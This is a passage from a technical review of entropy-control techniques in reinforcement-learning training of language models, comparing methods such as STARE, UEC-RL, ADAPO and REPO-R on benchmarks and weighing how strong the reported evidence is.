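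The researchers tested how strong the push toward higher entropy has to be by applying it constantly. A multiplier of 1.01 was enough to slow the entropy collapse, 1.05 or more made entropy grow steadily, and 2 or more made it diverge. Where entropy did stabilize, it was high enough to hurt training. With the entropy target in place, multipliers from 1.05 to 1.5 all kept entropy near 0.3 nats.

Across six models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, STARE's average accuracy was 3.4 to 5.9 points higher than that of the team's own GRPO baseline. The longest comparison ran for 5,000 steps on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The baseline's accuracy peaked around step 1,000, when its entropy was close to zero. STARE's accuracy kept improving as its responses lengthened, an example of healthy length growth.

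STARE can lower entropy only by switching itself off and letting GRPO bring it down. In a run where entropy rises under GRPO itself, STARE would do nothing to stop the rise.

### Exploring only where the model fails

UEC-RL, a method from Wang, Wei and colleagues, controls entropy without measuring it during training. If every response to a prompt is wrong, it samples a larger group at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. Of these responses, it keeps only those with a positive advantage. To counter the resulting rise in entropy, it stores recent successful responses and trains on them again at regular intervals.

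Wang and colleagues' proof that this replay lowers entropy holds only for responses that are already likely. Rewarding a rare token raises entropy at first, as in the three-token example. Replay lowers it only after the token has become common.

On Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, the image model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 55.4% with UEC-RL and 50.8% with GRPO. The paper reports this as a 37.9% relative improvement, but that figure compares the two methods' gains over the untrained model, which scored 38.4%. The UEC-RL score itself is 9% higher than the GRPO score. Entropy and response length were also steadier with UEC-RL than with the other methods.

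The method's gain over GRPO depended on both the extra exploration and the replay. Removing the extra exploration lowered accuracy by 5.0 points, to about GRPO's level. Without the replay, entropy grew too far and accuracy fell by 5.9 points, to slightly below GRPO's. The best balance between the two depended on the temperature and the number of stored responses, and Wang and colleagues warn that both settings may need tuning for each task.

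### How implementation details change entropy

The same clipping limits can lower entropy in one program and raise it in another. In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, a team at Apple found that common training software rounds log-probabilities to BF16 before it calculates the ratios used for clipping. For tokens with probabilities between about 0.03% and 2%, BF16 stores log-probabilities in steps of 1/32. Near the upper limit of 1.28, the software can record a ratio only as 1.245 or 1.284. A true ratio of 1.27 becomes 1.284 about two thirds of the time, so the software clips the token too early. Near the lower limit of 0.80, a true ratio of 0.79 becomes 0.804 almost half the time and escapes clipping. Both errors tend to lower entropy.

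The team proves a slightly different claim, that rounding makes the recorded ratio too high on average. By its formula, the average error for these tokens is below 0.01%, so the coarse steps probably matter more.

Rounding changed whether clipping applied for fewer than 0.1% of tokens, but removing the rounding and training in FP16 together had a large effect on entropy. The team trained Qwen3-8B to complete tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, with an upper clipping limit of 0.28. Averaged over three runs each, entropy collapsed without the two changes and rose rapidly with them. Someone who copies the 0.28 limit from a published recipe but uses more precise software could therefore see entropy climb where the original run was stable.

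The base model also matters. On Qwen3, GRPO usually lost more entropy than RLOO with one update per batch. On Qwen2.5-32B, entropy collapsed quickly under RLOO but not under LOOP, a close relative of GRPO.

### Control when entropy is already rising

The Apple study also has the best evidence on entropy that rises too far. It compares GRPO with a method labeled DAPO, which uses only the Clip-Higher part of DAPO. It also tests two controllers designed to keep entropy at its starting level.

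ADAPO raises the upper clipping limit by 5% after each round in which entropy is too low and lowers it by 5% when entropy is too high, keeping the limit between 0.20 and 0.32.

The second, REPO-R, rescales each token's advantage according to its probability:

A′ = A − ζ |A| ln p

With ζ = 0.05, a token with a probability of 0.01 gets 23% more reinforcement in a correct response and a 23% smaller penalty in a wrong one. For a token with a probability of 0.9, both change by about half a percent. The software doubles ζ while entropy is too low and halves it while entropy is too high. If entropy stays too high, ζ turns negative and training starts to discourage rare tokens.

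The table shows results for Qwen3-32B, each averaged over three runs. The entropy figures compare the best checkpoint with the starting model.

| Training | AppWorld, normal / hard (%) | Entropy change | AIME 2024 / 2025 (%) | Entropy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 1 update per batch | 77 / 61 | −36% | 53 / 39 | +28% |
| GRPO | 67 / 46 | −57% | 51 / 36 | +40% |
| DAPO (Clip-Higher only) | 73 / 52 | +298% | 43 / 31 | +519% |
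| ADAPO | 78 / 58 | +102% | 46 / 34 | +198% |
| REPO-R | 73 / 54 | +7% | 49 / 35 | +117% |

On AppWorld, entropy quadrupled under Clip-Higher, but accuracy was still higher than with GRPO. On AIME, entropy rose sixfold and accuracy was eight points lower on the 2024 problems. A large rise in entropy can therefore accompany better or worse results, depending on the task. The 4,096-token limit on AIME responses may explain the difference, since it would penalize a model that became less certain and wrote more, but the experiments don't test this.

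On AIME, both controllers limited the rise in entropy and recovered some of the accuracy lost under Clip-Higher, but neither did better than plain GRPO. ADAPO's effect was limited because it cannot set the upper clipping limit below 0.20, GRPO's usual value, and entropy rose by 40% under GRPO itself. For a run like this, removing Clip-Higher would have been better than adding a controller.

The study also used AppWorld to test an entropy bonus with an adjustable weight. Entropy ended 6% below its starting level on the 8B model and 27% above it on the 32B model, and both models were more accurate than with GRPO. The explosions described earlier came from bonuses with fixed weights, so they may be due more to the lack of feedback than to the bonus itself.

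Preserving entropy also helped models learn a second task. When the team trained Qwen3-8B models on one task and then on the other, the models first trained with GRPO learned the second task poorly. Those first trained with DAPO or REPO-R had kept more entropy and learned it better.

### How strong the evidence is

The Apple study reports the spread over three runs for each setting. The main results for SIREN, AEnt, OPEFO, STARE and UEC-RL give one score per method, so we can't tell whether leads of one or two points would remain if the runs were repeated. STARE has the longest runs, and only STARE and the Apple study include models as large as 32 billion parameters. SIREN, AEnt, OPEFO and UEC-RL use models of at most 8 billion.

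Most of these studies also report the best checkpoint of each run. Xu and colleagues and Shen chose it by accuracy on the same benchmarks they report, and the Apple team did so for AIME. This inflates the scores and can hide a collapse, because a run that collapses at step 400 may be represented by an earlier checkpoint. In Xu and colleagues' table, the plain bonus scores higher than eight-update GRPO, even though entropy in the bonus run later grew out of control. The training curves are therefore better evidence of stability than the reported scores.

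Apart from the AIME runs on Qwen3-32B, these experiments mostly started from setups in which entropy falls under ordinary GRPO. None of them took a run whose entropy had already exploded and tried to bring it back. How a method would respond to rising entropy has to be judged mostly from its design:

| Method | What it measures | What it does when entropy is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Clip-Higher, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov | No entropy level | Continues as before |
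| SIREN | Entropy at selected positions | Pushes it down |
| AEnt | Entropy over the likelier tokens | Weakens the bonus |
| OPEFO | Estimated entropy change per token | Balances the next updates, without undoing the rise |
| STARE | Mean entropy of the batch | Returns to GRPO |
| UEC-RL | Whether every response failed | Continues its scheduled replay |
| ADAPO | Mean entropy of the batch | Lowers the upper clipping limit, to 0.20 at most |
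| REPO-R | Mean entropy of the batch | Discourages rare tokens |

A working controller keeps the entropy curve flat even when something else in the training is pushing entropy up, so the controller's own setting becomes a better warning sign than the curve. In ADAPO, for example, an upper limit stuck at 0.20 would mean that entropy was still too high and the controller could not adjust the limit any further to reduce it.
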